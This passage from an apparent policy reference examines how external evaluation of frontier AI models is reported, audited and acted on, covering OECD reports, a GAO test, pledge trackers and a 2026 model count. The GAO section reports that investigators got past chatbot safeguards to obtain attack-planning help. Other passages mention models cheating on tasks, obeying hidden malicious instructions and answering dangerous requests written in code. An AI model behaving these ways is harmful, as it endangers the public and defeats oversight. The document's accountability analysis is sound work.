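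Participating companies answer 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first section covers how a company identifies and evaluates risks, including through testing, so readers would expect it to cover outside evaluators. Each company decides how much to disclose. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 (9 to 60 pages each) and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.

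Part of the problem is that many of the questions ask whether a company does something but not how. A developer could truthfully answer that it uses external red-teaming whether it had hired one contractor for a weekend or several teams for two months. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some developers of leading models mostly cited their own published policies and were vague about how those policies work in practice.

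The OECD collects, publishes and analyses the reports, but it does not appear to check whether they are true. It has said that a place on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of a report and, if so, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers could then tell which answers nobody outside the company has checked.

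Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, according to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, because they thought it would penalise honesty and discourage companies from joining. This worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that keeps quiet, and it could stop reporting. But if nobody compares the answers, readers cannot easily see which developers use outside evaluators well.

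In May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter second version of its reporting form, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses (OECD, 2026). That should bring in more companies, but few small businesses develop frontier models. The OECD's next review will use reports submitted by 1 September. Even perfect answers would leave the Seoul promise largely unchecked, because the companies report on themselves and no government has to fill in the form.

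### Inquiries and requests for documents

Parliaments can question government officials, whose work the OECD framework does not cover. British committees have taken evidence from ministers and published letters from AISI's director, which is how the public learned that AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Committees can ask which models a state institute tested, how long it had and whether the developer fixed what it found. But they cannot easily judge the quality of a test, and they depend on officials to answer promptly.

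The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran its own external evaluation in spring 2026, testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but investigators got round these safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. With help from outside experts, GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

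GAO could not show how much the chatbots had added to its investigators' attack plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. The investigators had also used other sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that its results did not support comparisons between companies. OpenAI said it had since rerun the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and got more refusals, but GAO did not verify this.

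GAO's exercise shows that a public body can test products without a developer's permission, though only after release and only as a customer would see them. One of its officials told FedScoop that this was a departure from GAO's usual work of reviewing what the government does. That usual work may be more valuable here. Congress could ask GAO to find out how many models the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has tested, what access it had, and what became of its findings. GAO could then publish a summary without the classified details. However, intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, and the NSA plays a central part in the new American reviews.

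Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the chatbot tests, is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She has promised an early hearing on AI risks.

Members of the public can also request government documents. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, filed a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit over the unpublished federal framework for testing models. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government released 132 pages, but judges that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Such requests can show that a policy exists and who wrote it, but officials can withhold classified material, which probably includes most of what an outsider would need to judge the tests.

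### Trackers of company pledges

Several groups have graded companies on their promises to governments. In February 2025, the watchdog nonprofit the Midas Project (2025) published a tracker of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the commitments in public. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus. The tracker mainly concerned safety frameworks, so a good grade did not show that outsiders had tested a company's models.

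Researchers have more systematically reviewed an earlier set of pledges, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. One of these covered internal and external red-teaming. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, one of which was external red-teaming. They then searched the documents that all 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

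The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that had excellent security but did not describe it would score zero, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they keep them. They blame the design of the commitments, which included no monitoring, and suggest that companies publish a report within about six months of making a promise. The White House Accord sets its first deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 but still does not require public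 reporting.

There appears to be no comparable tracker for the governments that signed the Seoul statement. Governments are harder to grade than companies because their ministers promised only to promote a goal, while companies promised specific documents by a specific date.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Even when a promise is specific, it can be hard to tell whether it was kept. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. Google called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

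Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by AISI and other outside testers. But it said AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

The pledges on outside evaluation that companies made at Seoul were so loosely worded that a test by AISI after release did not clearly break them. The critics had a stronger case on disclosure, because the public could use a leading model for several weeks without being told who had tested it. Calling a release experimental does not make it less dangerous to users. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the commitments had defined "deployment" and set a deadline for companies to publish.

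Google's outside testing was also only partly independent. According to the Future of Life Institute, the testers chose their own methods, but Google paid them, and Google's own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. In July 2025, before the parliamentarians' letter, the institute urged Google DeepMind in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* to invest more in third-party evaluations and be more open about them.

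### How companies respond to outside findings

An evaluation can take place and be sound but change nothing. The largest study of what happens afterwards is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers at the Harvard centre published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down the findings:

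1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of the 211, the researchers judged that 179 met criteria for significant risk, which they had set in advance.
4. For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

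To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. Only 25 findings had a response that met these criteria.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy and documented some use of 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. This matters especially for the Seoul promise, because a government that promotes evaluations and then ignores the results has done little to reduce the danger.

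The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify. They do not claim that companies ignored the other 154 findings. Their definition of a specific response is strict. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives dangerous chemical instructions when someone asks in code. If the company trains the next version to refuse and writes that it has "improved robustness", the finding still counts as having no specific response. Companies may also have had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

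### Fixes that leave no public trace

Companies often repair a flaw before the public hears about it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a model. AISI has reportedly found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. OpenAI says it addressed important gaps that outside assessors pointed out, but the public cannot see what most such gaps were.

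Evaluations can look less effective than they are. A company may fix a published problem without mentioning the evaluator, so the finding looks ignored. Or it may fix a problem that the evaluator reported only in confidence, which a study of published reports would miss. Evaluations may also work by deterrence, if developers test more carefully because they know outsiders will look.

The response rate of 14 per cent could be much too low. If companies had quietly made adequate fixes for half of the 154 findings, the true rate would be 57 per cent. But the public record would look the same if they had fixed none, so silence should not count in a company's favour. A company can usually disclose that it has fixed a problem without explaining how to exploit it, at least once the fix has reached every version in use.

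*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to check fixes that a company makes privately. The company would send a record of what it did and why to both the evaluator and the body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the model, partly to make sure the fix had not caused another problem. The oversight body would get the full findings, including confidential ones, and evaluators would share anonymous information about recurring failures more widely. Outsiders would have to trust the oversight body instead of the developer.

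### A count of the models released in 2026

A simple way to test the Seoul promise is to count how many new frontier models have a published result from a government or an independent evaluator. The count below, made for this reference, covers the main models that five developers released in 2026, including those available only to selected customers. It leaves out smaller and cheaper lines such as Gemini Flash. The list of releases comes from company announcements and press reports, and it probably misses some, especially from October and November.

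The count includes government results that AISI published or the press reported. For independent evaluations, it uses METR's list and the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the start-up Gray Swan, as described in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. Gray Swan tests models for problems such as cheating on tasks and obeying malicious instructions hidden in files. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, although it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia.

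| Developer | Models released in 2026 | Published government result | Published independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
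| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | None found | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | None found | Grok 4.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | None found | None found |
| **Total** | **23** | **6 (26 per cent)** | **7 (30 per cent)** |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns, so 12 of the 23 models (52 per cent) have at least one published result. METR alone accounts for two models (9 per cent). All six government results concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

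The share for independent evaluations is probably too low because the count leaves out academic papers, general capability rankings, METR's shorter measurements, and outside tests reported only in a developer's system card. The Belfer Center researchers found 449 reports over about three and a half years, so a full search would add many more. The total also depends on how often companies release new versions. Anthropic accounts for almost half the models, and some of its releases may differ only slightly from the previous one.

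Secret tests leave a bigger gap in the count of government evaluations. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without listing the models, and AISI had access to a Fable model before release, but the count found no published AISI result for one. Governments may therefore have tested most of the 23 models. The count also omits GAO's chatbot tests because the published accounts do not identify the model versions.

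The count also doesn't measure quality or timing. Claude Opus 4.6 is in the government column because AISI used it as a comparison when testing Mythos Preview, and this counts as much as the full evaluation of Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra counts too, although the public saw AISI's results only after OpenAI had begun releasing the model. A published test for one danger, such as hacking, doesn't show whether anyone outside the company checked for the others.

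Governments could fill much of this gap, without revealing their test questions, by publishing only the name of each model they tested, the dates of the tests, the kinds of risk covered, and whether the developer responded to the findings.
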